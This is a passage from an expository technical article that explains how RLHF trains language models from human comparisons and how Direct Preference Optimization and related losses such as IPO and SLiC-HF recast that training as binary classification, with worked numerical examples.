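# Binary classification objectives as an alternative to reinforcement learning for aligning language models with human preferences

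## How RLHF learns from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate network called the reward model learns from those comparisons to score any answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026), Lambert treats RLHF as one stage of "post-training", the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Supervised training on example answers normally comes before RLHF, and many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

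Since 2023, a family of methods has dropped the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on human comparisons with a binary classification loss, the kind that could also train a spam filter. DPO and its relatives take most of their parts from RLHF, where those parts are easiest to understand.

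### The policy and supervised fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) treats the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the model's next-token probabilities as the policy.

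Since a complete response $y$ is a chain of such draws, the same network also fixes a probability for the whole response. It is the product of the token probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and log-probability −2.41. Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality. For an existing response, one pass through the network gives the exact log-probability and its derivative with respect to the weights.

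In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good example responses and adjust the model's weights to raise the log-probability of each response. Lambert explains that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it leaves out the prompt tokens, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions. The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its SFT stage used about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations by hired labellers. The researchers trained for 16 passes, even though the loss on held-out examples began to worsen after the first, because longer training still improved human ratings.

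Each SFT example raises the probability of one response, but the data doesn't mark any response as worse than another. Human comparisons supply that information, and people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an excellent one.

### From a comparison to a probability

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a labeller has marked as better. The usual notation is $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one. In the basic procedure, the SFT model generates both responses, and the labeller sees them side by side.

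The InstructGPT team had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted within one pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training batch fixed this. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, two labellers agreed only about 73% of the time.

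With that much disagreement, a model of the labels has to be probabilistic. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward $r$, which can be any real number, gives

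$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second form. The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability.

If two responses to a prompt have rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the first response wins 73% of comparisons. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards. DPO depends on the fact that a different constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt without changing any prediction.

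The model simplifies preferences by giving each response a single number. It therefore cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and it can represent two groups of labellers with opposite tastes only by averaging them. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, and the field seems to treat it that way.

### The reward model is a classifier

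Nobody observes the true rewards, so RLHF estimates them with a network $r_\phi(x,y)$ with weights $\phi$. The network takes the prompt and the complete response and returns a score. It is usually a copy of the SFT model, with the layer that predicts tokens replaced by a single linear layer that outputs one number.

The loss comes from maximum likelihood, that is, from choosing the weights under which the labels that people actually gave are most probable. For one pair, the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed label is $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$. The probability of all the labels together is the product over pairs. Taking the logarithm, averaging over the dataset $D$ and flipping the sign, so that training minimises the quantity, gives

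$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In the example above, if the labeller chose the response with reward 1.2, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the labeller chose the other response, the loss is about 1.31.

This is ordinary binary classification, and Rafailov and colleagues present it as such. To see why, show a classifier two responses in arbitrary order, with a label $z$ that equals 1 if the first is better and 0 if the second is. Let $\Delta$ be the first reward minus the second. The standard loss for a two-class problem, binary cross-entropy, is

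$$-\,z \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-z)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

Since the order of the two responses is arbitrary, we can always put the preferred one first. Then $z$ is always 1, the second term vanishes, and the remaining term is the reward model's loss. This is logistic regression on the difference between two scores produced by a large neural network.

The derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - 1$. Its magnitude is 0.73 when the model scores the preferred response one point below the other, 0.27 at one point above, and less than 0.01 at five points above. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore contribute almost nothing to training.

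After training, the network scores responses one at a time, although it learned only from pairs. Training on pairs fixes the differences between scores but leaves their overall level arbitrary, so the InstructGPT team shifted the scores to make the labellers' demonstrations average zero.

The part of RLHF that learns from human comparisons is already a classification problem, with a fixed dataset and a smooth loss. DPO and its relatives keep the human labels and a classification loss, but they replace the reinforcement learning that follows, which uses the reward model's scores to change the language model's behaviour.

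### The KL-penalised objective

The second half of RLHF looks for a policy whose responses score well without departing too far from where it started. The starting point is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model, and the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

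In this formula, $D$ supplies only prompts. The first term is the average score of responses that the policy generates. The second term penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, which measures how much their probability distributions differ. The divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized relative to the score.

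Because both terms are averages over the same responses, the penalty amounts to a deduction from each response's score:

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\,h_\theta(x,y)$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio, which is the response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model.

Suppose a response scores 1.2 and the policy has become about 20 times as likely as the reference model to produce it, a log-ratio of 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.3 and the net reward is 0.9. With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty rises to 1.5, which exceeds the score and makes the net reward −0.3.

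Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on whichever response the reward model rates highest. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons to avoid this. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, so its scores become unreliable when the policy moves far from them. The penalty also preserves variety by keeping the policy from settling on a single answer to each prompt. The InstructGPT researchers also found that RLHF reduced performance on public language benchmarks, so in their main models they added a third term that continued some training on pretraining text.

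### Why the gradient cannot pass through sampled text

Training a neural network normally involves computing how a small change in each weight would change the loss. This is routine for the reward model, because the responses are fixed and only the scores depend on the weights. In the KL-penalised objective, the responses also depend on the weights, because the language model generates them by randomly sampling discrete tokens. A tiny change to the weights might move a word's probability from 0.40 to 0.41, but the sampled word either stays the same or changes to another one, so gradients can't be backpropagated from the score through the text.

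The average score is a smooth function of the model's weights, so Rafailov and colleagues are slightly imprecise when they say the objective is not differentiable. Computing the average exactly would mean summing over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, which is far too many to sum over. Sampling responses instead avoids the sum, but backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, cannot pass through the sampling step.

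Reinforcement learning gets round the obstacle with an identity. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient of the average is itself an average:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

One can estimate the right-hand side by generating some responses, scoring them, and weighting the gradient of each response's log-probability by that response's score. Xiao and Zhu point out that any reward function works, differentiable or not, because the score enters only as a number. The identity also holds even though $R$ contains the policy's own log-probability, because the extra term this creates averages to zero. In effect, the update is SFT on the model's own output, with each response weighted by its score and negative weights allowed.

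The estimate is correct on average but very noisy for any one batch. Subtracting a baseline, which is an estimate of the score that responses to the prompt usually get, reduces the noise without changing the average. The difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a response, or a single token, turned out than expected.

### One step of PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that InstructGPT and most early RLHF work used for this stage. A training step runs as follows.

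1. **Sample.** The policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch. InstructGPT drew on 31,000 prompts, with no human labels attached. The program stores the probability that the policy gave each token at this moment; call this snapshot $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

2. **Score.** The reward model gives each finished response one number, credited at the last token. The reference model computes its own log-probabilities for the same text, and the KL deduction applies token by token. Because log-probabilities add up, the total is exactly the $R(x,y)$ above.

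3. **Estimate the advantage.** A value network predicts, at every token, how much reward is still to come. The advantage $A_t$ is the reward that did come from that token onward minus the prediction. If the prediction was 0.5 and the remaining reward came to 0.9, the advantage is 0.4. Practical versions blend predictions from several positions to reduce noise further.

4. **Update within a clipped range.** For each token, let $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, the factor by which the token's probability has changed since sampling. PPO maximises the average of

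$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint, and a common value for $\epsilon$ is 0.2. At the first update every ratio is 1. If a token's advantage is 0.4, its term in the objective grows with the ratio until the ratio reaches 1.2 and the term reaches 0.48. Beyond that, the term is constant and contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the gradient that makes the token less likely disappears once the ratio falls below 0.8. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still corrects it. The value network trains at the same time, on the squared error of its predictions. After a few updates on the batch, the program discards the responses and samples new ones.

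Clipping and the KL penalty restrain the policy in different ways. Clipping limits the size of each step by comparing the policy with its own version from a few updates ago. The KL penalty uses the SFT model for comparison and penalizes the policy's total distance from it. Xiao and Zhu use one symbol for both comparison models, which makes the two easy to confuse.

A PPO run usually holds four networks in memory:

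| Network | What it computes | During PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Token probabilities, and the responses drawn from them | Trained |
| Reference model | Token probabilities for the KL penalty | Frozen |
| Reward model | One score for each complete response | Frozen |
| Value network | Expected remaining reward at each token | Trained |

All four are language models or close copies of one. In InstructGPT, the value network started from the reward model's weights. The team kept its reward models to 6 billion parameters, partly to save computing power and partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable, an early sign of the difficulties that PPO's critics later stressed. Some later REINFORCE-style algorithms, based on an older and simpler policy-gradient method, estimate the advantage without a value network, and Lambert lists the memory saved as one of their benefits. These algorithms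 still have to generate and score new text throughout training.

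## How DPO turns the language model into the classifier

PPO searches for a better policy by generating responses, scoring them and adjusting the weights. DPO begins with the same KL-penalised objective, but Rafailov and colleagues first solve it algebraically. The solution links each reward function to a single best policy, so the reward can be written in terms of the policy. Replacing the score in the reward model's loss with that expression gives a classification loss in which the language model is the only network to train.

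### The optimal policy in closed form

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$, and let the policy $\pi$ be any probability distribution over responses, whether or not a particular network could produce it. Write $h_\pi(x,y)$ for the log-ratio of a response, $\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\,h_\pi(x,y)\big]$$

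Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum without changing which policy is best. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the reward and the reference probability then combine into a single quantity $u$:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log u(x,y)\big], \qquad u(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If $u$ were a probability distribution, this average would be the KL divergence of the policy from it, and the best policy would simply equal $u$. But the values of $u$ don't add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing them by their sum fixes this. The sum is called the partition function:

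$$Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and $\beta$, so the policy does not affect it. By Gibbs' inequality, the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

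This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. At $\beta = 0.1$ the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and their sum, $Z$, is about 2.15. The table gives the best policy for this value of $\beta$ and two others.

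| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.1 | Best policy, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

The formula is older than DPO. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) credits it to 2010 work by Peters and colleagues. The formula is hard to use directly on language models because $Z(x)$ is again a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by using the formula in reverse, to express the reward in terms of the language model.

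### From the policy back to the reward

Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $h_{\pi^*}$ is the log-ratio for the best policy.

In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.1$, the first term is −0.077 for A, 0.023 for B and 0.123 for C. Adding $\beta\log Z$, which is 0.077, to each recovers the rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

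So the optimal policy and the reference model together determine the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. In *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert describes the optimal policy and the reward model as two views of the same object.

The constant is still the sum that nobody can compute. It drops out because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt:

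$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \big[\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_1) + \beta\log Z(x)\big] - \big[\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_2) + \beta\log Z(x)\big]$$

The two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel, which leaves

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_1) - \beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)\big)$$

This formula gives the probability that a person prefers one response to another, using only the log-probabilities of the two responses under two language models. If the responses answered different prompts, the constants would differ and would not cancel, so the sum would stay in the formula.

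The cancellation also works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry by treating each ranking as a series of choices: the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. Each choice is among responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels every time. Rafailov and colleagues derive a loss for this case, though Lambert notes that practitioners use it far less than the pairwise one.

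### The loss and what it classifies

Nobody knows $\pi^*$ in advance. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable, just as reward model training does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio for the trainable policy. The resulting policy matches RLHF's optimum only under certain conditions on the labels, the data and the network.

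The implicit reward of a response is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than under the reference model, and negative if less probable. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. The DPO loss is then $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$, which is the reward model's loss with implicit rewards in place of the reward network's scores. Lambert thinks people often miss that DPO, which appears to train only a policy, is also fitting a reward model.

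The classifier takes a prompt with two responses and predicts which response the labeller preferred. Its logit, the number that the logistic function converts to a probability, is the margin. A positive margin means that the model ranks the two responses in the same order as the labeller did.

DPO classifies which of two responses is preferred, not whether a single response is good or bad. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so rewards of 3.2 and 2.7 give the same loss as −2.7 and −3.2, even though both responses have become much more probable in the first case and much less probable in the second. The labels also don't record how strong a preference is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the loss uses only the direction of a preference, so a labeller's near-tie counts as much as an obvious choice.

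The responses in the dataset are fixed text, so DPO avoids the obstacle that forced RLHF to use reinforcement learning and can compute the gradient with ordinary backpropagation.

### One pair, worked through

Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that training is already under way. The calculation needs four log-probabilities:

| | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
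| Preferred response | −40 | −42 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Dispreferred response | −50 | −47 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. The modelled probability that a person prefers the first response is $\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.62, and the loss is $-\log 0.62$, about 0.47. If the labeller had chosen the other response, the margin would be −0.5 and the loss about 0.97. At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio and every margin is zero. The modelled probability is then 0.5 for every pair, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

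The reference model already assigned the preferred response a higher log-probability, −42 compared with −47, but this adds nothing to the margin, which depends only on how the policy's log-probabilities differ from the reference model's. A preferred response can therefore be much less probable than the rejected one, perhaps because it is longer, and still give a positive margin. If the policy's log-probabilities were −80 for the preferred response and −50 for the rejected one, and the reference model's were −82 and −47, the margin would again be 0.5.

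### Rewards that differ only by prompt

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO's implicit reward can express any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can. This holds even though the implicit reward must be $\beta$ times a log-ratio between two probability distributions, while an ordinary reward network can give any score to any response.

Their proof groups reward functions into equivalence classes. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt:

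$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$$

Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since preferences depend only on differences between rewards. They also lead to the same optimal policy. In the formula for $\pi^*$, adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator and every term of $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so the ratio doesn't change. The policy determines the response but not the prompt, and adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't favor any of them.

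Theorem 1 of the paper states that every equivalence class contains a reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward $r$ in the class gives this reward. The amount subtracted depends only on the prompt, so the new reward is still in the class, and by the rearranged formula it equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the three-response example, this turns rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 into −0.077, 0.023 and 0.123.

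Each class has only one such reward, because adding a further nonzero constant $c$ to all three numbers would multiply all three probabilities by $e^{c/\beta}$, and they would no longer sum to 1. The theorem requires $\beta$ to be positive and the reference model to give every response nonzero probability, which a standard language model does. It concerns probability distributions in general, and does not guarantee that training a particular network on a finite set of labels will produce the right one.

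Because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1, DPO's implicit rewards need no shift to fix their level, whereas the InstructGPT team had to shift its reward model's scores. The same requirement means a policy can make one response more probable only by taking probability from others, while a reward network can raise its scores for every response at once. The subtracted constant varies by prompt, so a response with an implicit reward of 0.3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response with 0.1 on another.

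### Reading the gradient

The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they vanish when the loss is differentiated with respect to the weights. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

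Training moves the weights against this gradient, so the minus sign at the front disappears from the update.

- **$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$** is the direction that raises the log-probability of the preferred response. It is the same as the SFT update on that response.
- **$-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$** is the direction that lowers the log-probability of the dispreferred response, or SFT in reverse.
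- **$\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$** is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order.
- **$\beta$** multiplies the whole update.

In the worked example, the weight is $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start of training. As in reward model training, badly misordered pairs count most: at a margin of −2, the weight is 0.88. (In the appendix to the DPO paper, the derivation has the two responses swapped inside the logistic function, which would make the weight grow on pairs that are already in the right order. The gradient in the main text is correct.)

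The reference model affects the gradient only through this weight. Without the weight, the update would raise the log-probability of the preferred response and lower that of the dispreferred response at a constant rate, no matter how far the policy had moved. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so the objective would keep improving as the dispreferred response became less likely.

Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight can make the language model degenerate. Their evidence is a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of dispreferred ones without DPO's weight. When prompted to summarise a Reddit post, the trained model produced a few words and then repeated "when" over and over. The team left the baseline out of its summarisation and dialogue comparisons because the baseline's output was mostly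 meaningless. The paper shows only a few samples. The baseline can also scale down the term that lowers the log-probability of dispreferred responses, so it may differ from DPO in more than the missing weight.

Kruzhilov (2026) reports a later, more moderate result in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, where he trained a small language model with a constant weight of one half. Training was less stable than in any of his runs with an ordinary weight, but the model reached one of the lowest losses on held-out pairs. He notes that small learning rates, short training and limits on gradient size also restrain the policy. A low loss on pairs doesn't prove that a model still writes readable text, but the result suggests that removing the weight need not ruin a short, cautious run.

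### What beta does

In the KL-penalised objective, $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. In the earlier table, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.02 raised the probability of the best response from 0.12 to 0.98. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* notes that a large $\beta$ limits how much reward the policy can gain.

The DPO loss has no separate KL term. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the constraint enters only through the reference model's place in the loss. In this loss, $\beta$ converts log-ratios into logits. Suppose many people judge the same pair and 73% choose the first response. The loss on that pair is lowest when the modelled preference is also 0.73, which requires a margin of 1. The gap between the two log-ratios must be $1/\beta$, which is 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 2 at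 $\beta = 0.5$. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy has to move further from the reference model to express the same preference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

Kruzhilov adds that $\beta$ reflects how noisy the labels are. If people choose less consistently than the standard Bradley-Terry model assumes, the coefficient in the DPO loss is the KL penalty divided by a noise scale, which the usual formulation sets to 1. A coefficient of 0.1 could mean a penalty of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1 or a penalty of 0.2 with a noise scale of 2, and it is impossible to tell which from preference labels alone.

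The gradient of the DPO loss is multiplied by $\beta$. At the start of training, every pair's weight is one half, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-ratio gap has magnitude $\beta/2$. Reducing $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model in theory, but at a fixed learning rate it also makes each step smaller.

Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a public preference dataset with plain gradient descent, varying $\beta$ and holding the learning rate constant. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model reached 0.83 per token at $\beta = 0.002$ but only 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$, as the usual account predicts. But at even smaller values of $\beta$, the policy hardly moved.

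To explain this, he assumes that training on a pair effectively stops when the derivative falls below some tolerance $\tau$, which stands for noise, a falling learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ equal to $\tau$, where $\Delta$ is the log-ratio gap, gives the gap at which training stops:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big)$$

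If $\beta$ is no more than twice $\tau$, the derivative is too small from the start and the policy does not move. The gap is widest when $\beta$ is about 4.6 times $\tau$ and shrinks above that. In his main experiment $\tau$ was about 0.0006, which puts the widest gap near $\beta = 0.003$, far below the values Rafailov and colleagues used. Within the range of those values, his results still fit the usual rule that a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further.

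Comparing losses is also an unreliable way to choose $\beta$. The loss depends only on $\beta$ times the gap, so a gap of 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the same loss as a gap of 5 at $\beta = 0.2$. Two of Kruzhilov's runs had nearly identical losses on held-out data, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to instructions, differed by about 14 percentage points.

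He proposes dividing the loss by $\beta$ and subtracting a constant. This removes the factor of $\beta$ in front of the gradient and leaves the best policy unchanged. He doesn't claim that the change trains better models than ordinary DPO with a well-chosen learning rate. His experiments used models of up to 4 billion parameters and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The effect was clearest with plain gradient descent and less visible with AdamW, a common optimiser that adjusts for gradient size.

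These results qualify Lambert's claim that $\beta$ explicitly sets DPO's distance from the reference model. The claim describes the optimum, but in a real run the distance also depends on the learning rate and on when training stops, and the DPO loss does not measure it. PPO, by contrast, estimates the divergence on new responses throughout training, and some implementations adjust the penalty as they go.

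### What DPO drops and what it keeps

Of the four networks in a PPO run, DPO keeps only the policy and the reference model. The implicit reward replaces the separate reward network. DPO also has no value network. Rafailov and colleagues interpret $\beta\log Z(x)$ as a measure of the reward the reference model can expect on a prompt, which is the kind of baseline a value network can supply in PPO. In DPO, this term cancels within each pair, so it doesn't need to be estimated.

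DPO also generates no text during training. In the original recipe, the reference model produces two responses to each prompt beforehand, people label them, and training uses this fixed dataset. Each step computes the log-probabilities of a batch of responses under the policy and the reference model, subtracts the reference values from the policy values, and backpropagates the loss through the policy. Because neither the reference model nor the dataset changes, developers can compute the reference log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory compared with running both models together.

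Every margin is measured from the reference model, even if that model isn't in memory. Ideally, the reference is the SFT model that generated the responses in the dataset, but that model is often unavailable when developers use public data. For a set of dialogues generated by an unknown model, Rafailov and colleagues trained an existing language model on the preferred responses alone and used the result as the reference. This brings the reference closer to the text in the dataset, though it cannot reproduce the model that generated it.

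In its basic form, DPO needs labelled pairs for every prompt it trains on. PPO needs labels only to train the reward model, and can then learn from unlabelled prompts, as InstructGPT did.

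## Other classification losses for preference pairs

DPO applies the logistic loss to the margin. Statisticians have long used other losses for two-class problems, and several also work on preference pairs. The best-known alternatives to DPO differ mainly in which loss they use, whether they keep the reference model, whether they average log-probabilities over the length of a response, and whether they add an SFT term.

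### The loss as a function of the margin

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, wrote DPO and two of its rivals in a single form. If $m$ is the margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[f(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The function $f$ converts a margin $m$ into a penalty. Classification methods choose a convex $f$, one whose curve never bends downwards. They don't count errors directly, with a penalty of 1 for a negative margin and 0 for a positive one, because that function is flat everywhere except at zero and gradient descent can't reduce it. The logistic loss gives DPO. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, comes from support vector machines and gives a version of SLiC-HF. The squared loss, $(m-1)^2$, gives Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Tang and colleagues also require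 $f$ to slope downwards at $m=0$, so that training starts by raising the margin.

The table gives each loss and its slope at three margins. Training raises the margin where the slope is negative and lowers it where the slope is positive.

| Margin | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 (slope −0.73) | 2 (slope −1) | 4 (slope −4) |
| 0.5 | 0.47 (slope −0.38) | 0.5 (slope −1) | 0.25 (slope −1) |
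| 3 | 0.05 (slope −0.05) | 0 (slope 0) | 4 (slope 4) |

At a margin of 3, the logistic loss still pushes the margin up weakly, while the hinge loss has no effect. The squared loss pushes the margin back towards 1, and its penalty is as large as for the misordered pair at −1. This would be a defect in ordinary classification, because it penalises correct predictions for having a large margin. In preference training, the margin also measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model on that pair, so the penalty discourages the policy from moving too far.

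Tang and colleagues prove that, as in DPO, the policy that minimises the loss for any such $f$ is the best policy, under the KL-penalised objective, for the reward function that minimises the same $f$ on the same pairs. Changing $f$ therefore changes the reward inferred from the labels. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic loss recovers the Bradley-Terry reward. With the squared loss, a response's reward depends on how often it beats a random response from the same source as the data.

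SLiC-HF appeared in the same month as DPO, May 2023. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, wanted a simpler alternative to PPO that could also use human feedback collected for a different model. The name stands for Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback. The original loss differs from the hinge version above:

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)$$

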